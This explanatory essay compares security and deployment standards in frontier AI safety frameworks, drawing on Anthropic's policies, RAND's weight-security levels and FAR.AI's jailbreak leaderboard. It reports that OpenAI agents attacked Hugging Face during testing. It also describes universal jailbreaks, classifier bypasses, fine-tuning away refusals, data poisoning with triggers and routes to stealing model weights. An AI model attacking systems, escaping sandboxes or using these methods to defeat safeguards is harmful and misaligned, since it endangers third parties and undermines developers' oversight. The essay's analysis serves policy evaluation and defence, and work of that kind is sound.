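# Security Standards and Deployment Standards in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks: Why Less Is Known About Security

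## The two standards and why a framework needs both

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy published by a developer of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. In it, the developer says which model abilities would be dangerous enough to need stronger protection, and what that protection will be. METR, a non-profit AI safety organisation, proposed the idea in 2023, and that September Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first such policy. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write their own, and four more have since done the same. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

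The frameworks provide for two kinds of protection. A deployment standard covers what people can do with a model through the developer's own service, such as a chat application. A security standard covers theft of the model and tampering with the model or the systems that hold it. METR found deployment measures in all twelve frameworks and measures to secure the model itself in every framework except that of Naver, a South Korean internet company. But outsiders know much less about security than about deployment, partly because of what each standard requires a company to show.

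### How a threshold triggers protection

Nine of the twelve frameworks rely on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, which the developer sets in advance, at which a model needs stronger protection. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) includes a typical one called CBRN-3, which is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model at that level needs both the Deployment Standard and the Security Standard of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Models well below it stay on the baseline, ASL-2.

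Anthropic must show that a new model is far enough below the threshold or treat the model as having crossed it. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company first applied the two standards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed ASL-3, although it had not established that it did.

Anthropic then has to satisfy itself that its protections are good enough. Staff make the case in a Safeguards Report, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to accept it, and the decision goes to the board. If the protections fall short and no stopgap is adequate, Anthropic must replace the model with a less capable one if it missed the deployment standard, or delete the weights if it missed the security standard.

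Some thresholds require only one standard. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, version 2.2 required the Security Standard and a written case that the company had addressed the risk of models pursuing their own goals. The Security Standard also applies earlier in a model's life than the Deployment Standard. Anthropic could continue training a dangerous model with only the Security Standard in place, which makes sense because a thief can steal a model before its release. OpenAI has a similar rule for its highest danger level, "Critical", which requires safeguards during development whether or not the company plans a release. In September 2026, OpenAI put a model at that level for the first time. *Path to Astra* describes a system that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop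 ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

### Two routes to the same misuse

Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. They are stored in very large files that people can copy. Someone who wants to misuse a model that a company keeps to itself therefore has two ways to do it.

The most obvious way for someone to get a model's help with a biological weapon is to open an account and ask. The developer has trained the model to refuse, so the person needs a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting that gets around the refusal. The jailbreak may also have to get past classifiers, which are separate models that read inputs and outputs and block dangerous ones. Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks, meaning reusable prompting strategies that reliably defeat the whole set of safeguards. It reasons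 that building a weapon takes a long time and many exchanges, so a jailbreak that works once for one question is of little use. Each further exchange also gives the developer another chance to notice the misuse.

The other way is to steal the weights and run the model on different machines. The thief's copy runs without the classifiers and monitoring, which are on the developer's systems, and the developer has no account to close. The weights do include the model's trained refusals, but a thief can remove those with further training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, reversed protections against harmful modification with fewer than 100 examples. That research concerns models whose developers had published the weights, but a thief would have the weights too. Anthropic aims to strengthen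 its classifiers against a new jailbreak within days or weeks, but it cannot patch a stolen copy.

Theft of a model's weights makes the deployment safeguards irrelevant for whoever has the copy. METR states as a general rule that deployment safeguards depend on security, and quotes G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, which defines its deployment levels presuming that nobody has breached its information security. Anthropic makes a related admission in a footnote to its own test for deployment safeguards, saying that the test might be difficult or impossible to pass if a company released the weights.

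A company with strong security still needs deployment safeguards. Even if it guarded its weights perfectly, any customer with an effective jailbreak could get weapons advice from its model. A framework with only one of the standards would leave either weight theft or misuse by customers unaddressed.

How much danger a theft adds depends partly on what anyone can already download. Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If an open model with the same dangerous abilities arrives within the year, the theft has given the thief little more than a head start. This is a fair objection to treating weight security as a lasting barrier to misuse, but it applies equally to deployment safeguards, since nobody needs to jailbreak a service when they can download its equivalent.

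### What else security has to protect

An attacker may prefer to alter a model rather than steal it. The developer would then go on serving customers a model that somebody else had changed. Anthropic defines its security standards broadly enough to include this, as protection against unauthorised access, theft or compromise throughout a model's life. Bengio and colleagues report that as few as 250 malicious documents inserted into the training data can make a model misbehave whenever a prompt contains a chosen trigger.

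The main test in the ASL-3 Security Standard is about the theft of model weights. The standard also addresses tampering in its detailed controls, which commit Anthropic to keeping compromised software and hardware out of the development process. A company that passes the main test is therefore claiming protection mainly against theft, and less against sabotage.

The attackers that Anthropic listed in 2025 were all people or organisations, but more recently the model itself has become something to guard against. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes what the company changed afterwards. It now thinks frontier training should happen without live internet access. It runs models inside sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a program can reach) and virtual machines, cuts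 the whole computing cluster off from the internet, and has its strongest models try to break out.

### The ASL-3 criteria side by side

Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, but it first applied ASL-3 under version 2.2, and the May 2025 report reprints both standards in full. The table shows shortened versions side by side.

| | ASL-3 Deployment Standard | ASL-3 Security Standard |
|---|---|---|
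| Overall test | Measures are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question" | Measures leave the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" |
| Threat modelling | Make a compelling case that the company has mapped the ways an adversary could catastrophically misuse the system | Follow best practice, such as the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of attack techniques, to connect threats, assets and lines of attack |
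| Protections | Build layers of defence, each able to catch attempts that pass the one before | Align with industry frameworks on access control, secure development, monitoring, staffing and existing guidance |
| Testing | Demonstrate by red-teaming that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to extract seriously dangerous help consistently | Develop plans to audit the design and implementation of the security programme |
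| Repair | Show that the company will find and fix jailbreaks promptly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in danger | Keep management up to date on efforts to fix what the audits find |
| Monitoring | Say in advance what evidence would show that risk is within the accepted range, and review it regularly | Manage logs, watch sensitive assets, test for vulnerabilities and lay traps for intruders |
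| Trusted users | Set criteria for giving some users a version with fewer safeguards, and demonstrate that other controls give equal assurance | No counterpart |
| Partners' systems | Document how models meet the criteria there too | The same |

The deployment column requires Anthropic to demonstrate that its protections work. In red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to defeat a protection in order to find its weaknesses, the attackers must mostly fail. The security column describes how to run a good security programme, including what to follow, what to align with and what plans to develop. A company could do all of this without learning whether a capable thief would get in.

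The contrast between the two standards is only partial. Anthropic says it expects the security audits to include independent testing by well-known expert red-teamers and a check of whether a sample of controls works in operation. But it does not set a result that the testers have to reach, and the findings go to management. The demonstration on the deployment side is also looser than it first appears, because Anthropic declined to set the hours of testing, the testers' level of access or the pass mark.

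The security standard defines its attackers more exactly than the deployment standard does. It covers hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees, and state-sponsored programmes that attack widely without picking a target. It excludes states that target Anthropic in particular, and roughly ten non-state groups that have the resources of a state and can build new attacks on unknown flaws. A footnote limits "employees" to people with no access to the systems that process the weights. Anyone who has standing access, or can request it for a limited time, counts as a "sophisticated" insider, and ASL-3 promises no particular protection against these insiders, although they are the people best placed to take the weights.

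OpenAI and Google DeepMind separate security from deployment in much the same way. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability, and security controls while the model is still in development. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sorts security into levels, an approach taken from the research organisation RAND, but handles deployment through assessment and review. Google DeepMind's reason is that deployment measures change more often and depend more on the particular danger.

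### Commitment, implementation and effectiveness

Three questions apply to either standard, and they are easy to confuse: what the company has promised (commitment), what it has put in place (implementation), and whether those measures work against the attackers it named (effectiveness).

For deployment, Anthropic committed to making Claude Opus 4 robust against persistent misuse. In May 2025 it reported that it had implemented classifiers on the model, which at first targeted only biological weapons. There was also some evidence of effectiveness. Anthropic had offered outside researchers rewards for finding universal jailbreaks, and this and other red-teaming found a small number of potential ones, for which Anthropic says it found remedies. This doesn't prove that the classifiers hold, but readers learned roughly how they fared when people outside the company attacked them.

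In security, for example, Anthropic expected that meeting the standard would take roughly 5–10% of its employees. This is the only figure in either set of criteria that the company could meet or miss. Anthropic later reported 5.2%, counting "security-adjacent" roles, and described the commitment as fulfilled. That is the company's own count, only just inside the range, and the report does not specify which jobs are security-adjacent. Even if the count is exactly right, it does not show whether a criminal group could get to the weights.

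Evidence of effectiveness is weak outside security too. Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD study of twenty organisations, which found that few systematically check whether their documented controls match what happens in practice. Oddly, the evidence gap is wider for security, even though the security commitment is in some respects more precise. It specifies attackers and a staffing figure, whereas the deployment text refers to "realistic" threat actors and sets no pass mark. A reader can therefore find an exact security commitment but almost no evidence, beyond the company's word, that the company has carried it out or that it works.

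## Why outsiders can test deployment safeguards but not security

Much of the public evidence about deployment safeguards comes from people who have attacked them. A researcher can open an account, ask a model for help with a weapon and read the answer. If the model refuses, the researcher can reword the request and try again, then try the same request on a competitor's model. The researcher can then publish a score without either company disclosing anything. Outsiders can't test security this way, because they would have to break into a company's systems.

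### An invited attack in 2025

In early 2025, Anthropic published the results of paying outsiders to attack a prototype of the classifiers it later put on Claude Opus 4. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company recruited them through HackerOne, which organises rewards for finding flaws. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. They included university researchers, experienced testers of language models and motivated newcomers.

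Anthropic gave the participants ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions it got the model to answer. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Participants had more help than a real attacker would, because they knew how the system was built and most could submit a second time after learning which of their answers had passed.

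They worked for an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. The 90% confidence interval for the hours runs from 3,242 to 7,417, so Sharma and colleagues claim only "over 3,000". No report answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six when the graders required half as much detail as an unguarded model gives, but none answered more than five when the graders required as much detail as that model gives. Anthropic paid out $95,000.

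The prototype was clearly hard to break, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it useless as a product. Anthropic then built a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals. In an automated test, that version blocked about 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. But the participants had spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype, so their results don't show how hard the later version is to break.

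Anthropic traced one report of an apparent universal jailbreak to a programming error. The system was sending users up to 128 more tokens (fragments of words) after the classifier had flagged the output as harmful. Attacks on the whole running system exposed this error, which a test of the classifier alone would have missed. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grading more than the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues conclude that attackers tend to target the weakest component.

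### FAR.AI's leaderboard

By July 2026 FAR.AI, an outside research nonprofit, had tested the leading models of four companies through the interfaces they sell to software developers, and was ranking the companies against each other. The resulting *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) uses "security" to mean resistance to jailbreaks, so it ranks deployment safeguards and does not measure whether anyone could steal a model's weights.

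The team prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. It then built 1,500 jailbreaks, mostly by combining publicly known techniques. Software assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The team tested each jailbreak on a handful of requests first, and ran only the promising ones on the full set. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests (54 of 72) in at least one field.

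| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks, random search (1,000 tried) | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided (500 tried) | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |

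More than three quarters of the expert's combinations were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one field, compared with about 6% of the random ones. If $58 is the average cost over 63 jailbreaks, even the whole random search against Grok cost less than $4,000, which many university groups could afford.

The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing what FAR.AI spent by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. FAR.AI found none for Claude or GPT, so the $14,200 is an estimated floor for the average cost. To get it, FAR.AI worked out how common universal jailbreaks could be before its search would have been likely to find one, and how much an attacker would spend on average to find one if they were that common. The figure therefore depends on how much unsuccessful testing FAR.AI did, and a lucky attacker could spend much less. The same floor applies to Grok and Gemini in biology,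 where the random search also found no universal jailbreaks.

The technical report doesn't support the claim in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every field. A jailbreak had to be universal in only one field to count, and neither search found a universal one for Grok 4.5 in biology. The announcement also gives $24 as the price in Grok's weakest field, cyberattacks. But Timm and colleagues also tried a second method, in which the attacker screens jailbreaks one at a time and then pays to confirm that the chosen one is reliable. By that method, a jailbreak for cyberattacks cost $206, more than in any other field where Grok had a measurable price.

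The dollar amounts therefore depend a good deal on the method. The ranking is more reliable, since it stayed the same however the team varied the settings of that second calculation. FAR.AI describes the test conditions as "identical", but it tested Gemini about two weeks before the other three models and limited it to shorter answers. In the first round it also ran Claude and GPT at a medium level of reasoning, and Gemini and Grok at their highest. FAR.AI says that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference should have put Claude and GPT at a disadvantage, yet they still came out ahead.

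The grading has a more serious weakness. FAR.AI used automated graders and had people check 600 of the responses. The graders rarely reported a jailbreak where there was none (2.3% of the time), but they missed 23.6% of the real ones. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76% on average and only just pass. In biology the graders missed a third, so the same jailbreak would be expected to score about 67% and fail. Ten universal jailbreaks in biology did pass against the older Grok 4.3, so passing was possible, but Grok 4.5's zero in biology is weaker evidence than it looks. The zeros for Claude and GPT are less doubtful on this point, because people checked 100 responses from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreaks that the graders had missed.

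FAR.AI describes the leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". It fixed the attacks in advance and did not adapt them to a model's answers. It tested only ordinary chat, without tools, and judged whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They cover only what the companies charge for queries, not the risk that a company notices a stream of requests about nerve agents and closes the account.

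Other groups have made similar measurements. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduces a common test of how well AI systems resist jailbreaks. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the jailbreak researcher Xander Davies reported that every system tested had been jailbroken, although the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Outsiders can therefore track deployment safeguards over time, but nobody has comparable data on how long it takes to steal a company's weights.

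### Why the same approach fails for security

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the United States and the Computer Misuse Act in Britain make it a crime to break into a company's computers without permission. A researcher ranking four companies by how easily a thief could take their weights would need the consent of all four, and a company that expected to come last could refuse. By contrast, SpaceXAI could not keep Grok off FAR.AI's leaderboard just by declining to take part.

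Companies do authorise some people to attack their systems. Anthropic, for example, hires penetration testers to simulate break-ins and rewards researchers who report flaws. But the company decides who may attack, which systems they may touch and who reads the findings, so such tests are few and mostly private. They are also slow, since a realistic intrusion can occupy a team of specialists for weeks, while a jailbreak attempt takes seconds.

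Security testers also have to avoid causing the harm they are testing for. FAR.AI could get a model to write dangerous instructions and then keep them out of its report. But a tester who copies the weights out of the company to prove it can be done has put a second copy of a dangerous model somewhere less safe. Testers could take a dummy file instead, but only the company can plant one.

A jailbreak test examines one version of one model, whereas security depends on the whole organisation and its suppliers. In 2025 Anthropic considered four ways a thief might get in: through employees' devices, through suppliers such as cloud providers and the makers of software libraries, through its offices and staff, and through its own systems in the cloud. Once inside, the thief would still have to gain wider access and then move the data out. Anthropic also runs models on partners' systems and requires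 those partners to have equivalent controls. Questioning Claude Opus 4 would not show an outsider whether any of these routes was open.

Outsiders could not judge how safe the weights are from a list of controls alone, because safety also depends on how the controls work together and on the exceptions to them. Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls for ASL-3, but a thief needs only one way around them. Suppose that the defences on each of the four ways in would stop 95% of serious attempts. An attacker who tried all four would still get in about 19% of the time, if success on each route were independent of the others. Getting in would not guarantee stealing the weights, which are so large that a tight limit on outgoing data could make up for several failures elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it was still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls.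 This is normal for a growing company, but an outsider would need to know what the exceptions are to assess its security.

Deployment safeguards can fail at a single weak point too, as the 128-token error showed. But somebody who attacks a chatbot tests the model, the classifiers and the software between them all at once, without having to know which is weakest. The equivalent test of security would be an attempt to reach the weights by any available route. Reviewing one control at a time can easily miss a path that runs between them.

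Security and deployment safeguards both change all the time. A company may hire staff, install software, move work to another data centre and grant a temporary security exception in the same week, and any of these could reopen a route that testers had found closed. Deployment safeguards also change with each new model, but outsiders can test them again. When Grok 4.5 replaced Grok 4.3, FAR.AI repeated its tests and no longer found universal jailbreaks in biology, but found about as many as before, or more, in the other four fields. It could report this within weeks without any help from the developer.

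Outsiders also have no accepted method for assessing a company's security, even if the company let them in. Experts who contributed to *AI Security Priorities* (2026) put developing protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies and systems among the field's ten most important tasks. For deployment safeguards, FAR.AI's pass mark of 75% is arbitrary, but it is the same for all four companies.

### How much a clean record shows

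Suppose that testers attack a protection *n* times and never get through. It may be very strong, or they may have been unlucky. A standard way to limit the uncertainty is to ask how high the true success rate could be before a clean record became a one-in-twenty fluke. If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate:

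*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When *n* is large, the answer is close to 3 divided by *n*. FAR.AI used this shortcut to arrive at its $14,200.

| Independent attacks, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the attackers' success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A company learns little about its security from surviving one simulated break-in. After three failed attempts, the attackers' true success rate could still be as high as 63%. The company would need 59 failed attempts to lower that upper limit to 5%, and it is unlikely to commission that many full-scale exercises. A single successful break-in, however, proves that a way in exists. A handful of private tests can therefore expose a weakness, but they are poor evidence that none remains.

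The 3,000 hours that people spent attacking Anthropic's prototype can't be equated with the 3,000 trials in the table, because someone who spends forty hours on one idea has made something closer to a single attempt. Counting each of the 183 active participants as one trial gives an upper bound of 1.6%, and counting each of the 113 reports gives 2.6%. Both are still far lower than 63%. But a popular service has many users, and if the true rate were 1.6% per attacker, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one of a hundred similar attackers would succeed.

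The formula also assumes that future attackers will resemble past ones. Real attackers drop methods that fail, look for ones the testers never tried, and copy anyone who succeeds. Once somebody shares a universal jailbreak, the success rate for everyone who has it may jump from nearly zero to nearly 100% until the developer blocks it.

Anthropic's later tests show that the bound can be a very poor guide to what expert attackers can do. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of the classifiers, which participants in a bounty programme attacked 569,000 times without finding a jailbreak that answered all the test questions in enough detail. If those attempts had been independent trials, the success rate would almost certainly have been below one in 190,000. Yet experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the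 same version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

The clean record of early 2025 did not carry over to later systems either. When testers attacked a successor that still used separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, they found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight test questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. The successor refused far less legitimate traffic than the prototype from the first programme, which may partly explain why it was easier to break. The most recent system that Cunningham and colleagues tested has done better, with no universal jailbreak found in about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts. Judging by the earlier versions, this result is encouraging but provisional.

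Tests that use only fixed attacks are especially likely to overstate how strong a defence is. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), they can make it look "deceptively easy" to build a robust defence. This matters for FAR.AI's two zeros because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. They did so because these attacks cost too much to run at this scale, and they accept that such attacks can be particularly effective against the strongest models. The missing tests would therefore be most informative for Claude and GPT.

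The same problem affects security, probably more severely. An intruder may spend months studying one company before choosing a route. If three teams of testers all fail to get in with stolen passwords, that doesn't show what a bribed employee could do. The company will also repair whatever each team finds, so the next team faces a different system. Repairs are the main point of testing, but they mean nobody can simply add up the results of successive tests and put the total into the formula.

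Adaptive attackers thus weaken the bound for both standards, so neither 0.1% nor 63% is a reliable forecast of what a real attacker would achieve. The practical remedy for deployment is for more people to try more kinds of attack, since anyone can test a new idea against a public model. Testing a new attack on a company's security requires the company's agreement each time.

### What outsiders cannot see about deployment

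Not everyone with an account can freely test a model, because terms of service often restrict the testing that researchers want to do. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) describes how Midjourney, an image generator company, threatened account suspension or legal action against people doing certain kinds of research, particularly into copyright. The paper also found that companies that claimed to support independent research often did not make clear what they allowed. These findings date from 2024, and enforcement was often lax, but researchers whose work depends on access to a model have reason to be careful.

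In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers who find a jailbreak still have no safe and reliable way to report it to AI companies. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he has experience of the problem and an interest in it. Publishing jailbreaks is also difficult. FAR.AI removed details of the successful ones from its public report and offers the full version only to governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers, so most readers can see the scores but can't repeat the exact tests.

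Results from testing a model through one service may not apply to another. FAR.AI used each company's own interface for software developers, so its tests don't show how the same model behaves in a consumer app or on a partner's platform. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its classifiers were consistent across the places where it offered its models, but that there were technical differences in how it reviewed conversations afterwards and responded to new jailbreaks. An outsider could test the first claim by trying the same jailbreak on each platform. Outsiders can't see the review, though, and might notice it only if the company took action.

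Some customers also have fewer safeguards than the public. Anthropic lets vetted organisations apply for exemptions from certain classifiers, because legitimate biologists sometimes need answers that the classifiers would block. It continues to monitor these customers and can switch the classifiers back on. Someone with an ordinary account cannot find out how many exemptions exist or whether the vetting would stop a determined impostor. On these points, outsiders depend on what the company tells them almost as much as they do for security.

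Outsiders also cannot test the safeguards on a model that a company uses only internally. No customer could have tested the safeguards on the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example. FAR.AI's method works only on models already on sale, and staff may have been using a model for weeks or months before its release.

Outside tests can also make a company's safeguards look weaker than they are. FAR.AI's scores measure whether the model and its filters block misuse, so a company with mediocre filters and excellent monitoring would get no credit for detecting misuse afterwards.

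## What it means to claim a level of security

Calling model weights secure means little unless the company also specifies which attackers it expects to keep out. A strong password and a second login step will stop most amateurs, but not an intelligence agency that can bribe whoever holds the password. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to a scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report sorts attackers into five operational capacity categories (OC1 to OC5) and defines a security level for each (SL1 to SL5).

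### Five classes of attacker, five levels

| Level | What the system should stop | Who might attempt it | Some of what RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Hobbyists, and better hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Most professional but opportunistic attacks (OC2) | Individual professionals, and capable groups on low-priority jobs | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews, rewards for reporting flaws |
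| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Famous criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Software that makes the weights hard to copy, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber institutions (OC4) | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
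| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) | The strongest states, on the few operations they care about most | Weights on a completely isolated network except when in use for customers, eight independent layers |

The classes describe operations, so one organisation can appear in several of them. A skilled criminal group counts as OC2 when it attacks companies indiscriminately and as OC3 when it puts its full effort into attacking a single company. The most capable states can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. Whether SL4 would keep a particular state out therefore depends on how much that state wants the weights.

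RAND words the top level, SL5, more cautiously than the others. Systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" stop their attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND thought nobody could reach SL5 yet, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

All five levels concern the theft, copying, or imitation of weights. RAND left out sabotage, misuse through the ordinary service, and theft of the company's source code.

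### Thirty-eight ways to get closer to the weights

To work out what each level requires, RAND listed 38 "attack vectors", or ways an attacker could get closer to a model's weights, and sorted them into nine groups.

| Group | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a software flaw that the vendor does not know about (a zero-day) |
| Using stolen credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
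| Undermining the access controls | 4 | Using a backdoor that someone built into a security product |
| Going around the main defences | 3 | Finding a second, less protected copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that the equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device or, at the extreme, a military takeover |
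| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with software that the company builds into its own |
| People | 5 | Bribery, extortion, or getting an agent hired |

Many of these methods are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND included most of the 38 methods because it found evidence that someone had used them in a real attack. It included a few others because experts vouched for them. These include some AI-specific methods that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, and some state techniques that several experts knew of from unpublished cases.

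### How far the levels are expert judgement

RAND interviewed 32 experts (31, according to the report's conclusion). Nearly half were senior staff at frontier AI companies, to which the levels would apply, and eight of these 14 worked in security. The rest included government security specialists, people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats.

RAND asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation in each class was to succeed with each method against an average technology company with roughly SL1 defences. Success meant getting closer to the weights, even if several steps remained. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND showed them draft scores, invited corrections and held workshops. The published scores are therefore what RAND calls a "center of mass" of opinion, not mathematical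 averages. RAND says it disregarded claims that known attacks contradicted.

RAND used the scores to decide roughly which level each defence belonged in. It put the defence against each method in the level matching the weakest class of attacker that scored above 1 for that method. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker classes but above 1 for OC4 or OC5, so a company needs defences against them only from SL4 upwards. RAND then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts, without a formula, partly because some defences depend on each other and partly to provide back-up where one fails.

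The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details at SL3, and disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also insisted that a company cannot secure its weights unless it keeps the number of people with access in the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. RAND adds that the threat may be worse than its scores suggest, because most operations by the strongest states never become public. The scale is therefore least reliable at the levels the most dangerous models would need.

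A company that claims to be "at SL3" could mean that it can stop the attackers RAND uses to define that level, or that it has put in place the measures in RAND's SL3 benchmark. RAND estimates that these measures are the minimum needed to stop those attackers. An auditor can check whether the measures are in place, but can only predict whether they would stop a crime syndicate. RAND says that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company could implement every measure and still have its weights stolen, or it could protect them by other means. The prediction is also imprecise because RAND does not put numbers on the words "likely" and "most" in its definitions.

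### Why ASL-3 is not SL3

The number in an AI Safety Level refers to how dangerous a model is, while the number in a RAND level refers to the attacker. The two scales are easy to confuse because they look alike at the lower end. Anthropic describes its ASL-2 Security Standard as a system that "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers", which is close to RAND's definition of SL2.

The measures overlap at the next level too. The page *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) still lists the ASL-3 security controls that the company planned in October 2024. They included approval by several people before anyone can access the weights, fake weights as bait for intruders, sweeps for hidden devices and a programme against insider threats. RAND's SL3 benchmark has a counterpart for each. But Anthropic called the plans non-binding, and its policy only required it to align "where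 appropriate" with outside guidance, including RAND's.

SL3 and the ASL-3 Security Standard differ most over insiders. RAND counts disgruntled employees among the attackers that SL3 should stop, and calls reducing insider risk a key goal of the level. ASL-3 doesn't cover "sophisticated" insiders. Its nearest RAND equivalent is therefore SL3 without protection against the insiders who could do the most damage.

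Anthropic's categories of state attackers don't match RAND's either. Anthropic divides state programmes by whether they target the company specifically, whereas RAND would classify them by the strength of the operation. For ASL-4, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy mentioned only protection against "state-level adversaries", which could mean SL4 or SL5. RAND thought that a company could begin building towards SL4 in 2024 but that SL5 was not yet achievable.

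Anthropic's descriptions of ASL-3 also vary. In the summary at the front of version 2.2, it says it will check whether the weights are highly protected against "non-state attackers", but it later excludes around ten non-state groups as well as the insiders. Someone who read only the summary would think the company had promised more than it had.

### The change of 14 May 2025

Until May 2025, the only insiders whom Anthropic explicitly excluded from its ASL-3 security standard were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May, excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as "sophisticated" insiders whether or not a state had compromised them. Anthropic calls this a minor revision to a footnote. It first applied ASL-3 eight days after the revision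 took effect.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the company's reasons in its record of past changes. For weapons, Anthropic was mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so it judged that they added little to the risk. For models that can automate research, it was mainly worried about the models themselves sabotaging its work from inside, which doesn't require theft.

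The argument about weapons is reasonable, but the number of possible thieves is a poor guide to the harm one of them could do. A single employee who published the weights would give everyone a model without safeguards. The argument about research is weaker, because a rival that stole a model able to do a junior researcher's work could use it to speed up its own development, whether or not the model sabotaged anyone.

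Companies also can't easily exclude insiders without affecting the protection against outsiders. Criminals often get in by taking over an employee's account, and then they can do whatever the employee could. RAND says in its discussion of SL3 that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who pose as them. Although Anthropic no longer had to stop an employee who misused their own account, it still had to stop organised criminals who had stolen that account.

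The size of the excluded group depends on how many people have access to "systems that process model weights", a phrase Anthropic did not define. In 2024, Anthropic planned to remove standing high-level access to the weights and grant temporary access on request. This is good practice, but it does not shrink the excluded group, because Anthropic counts anyone who can request temporary access as a sophisticated insider.

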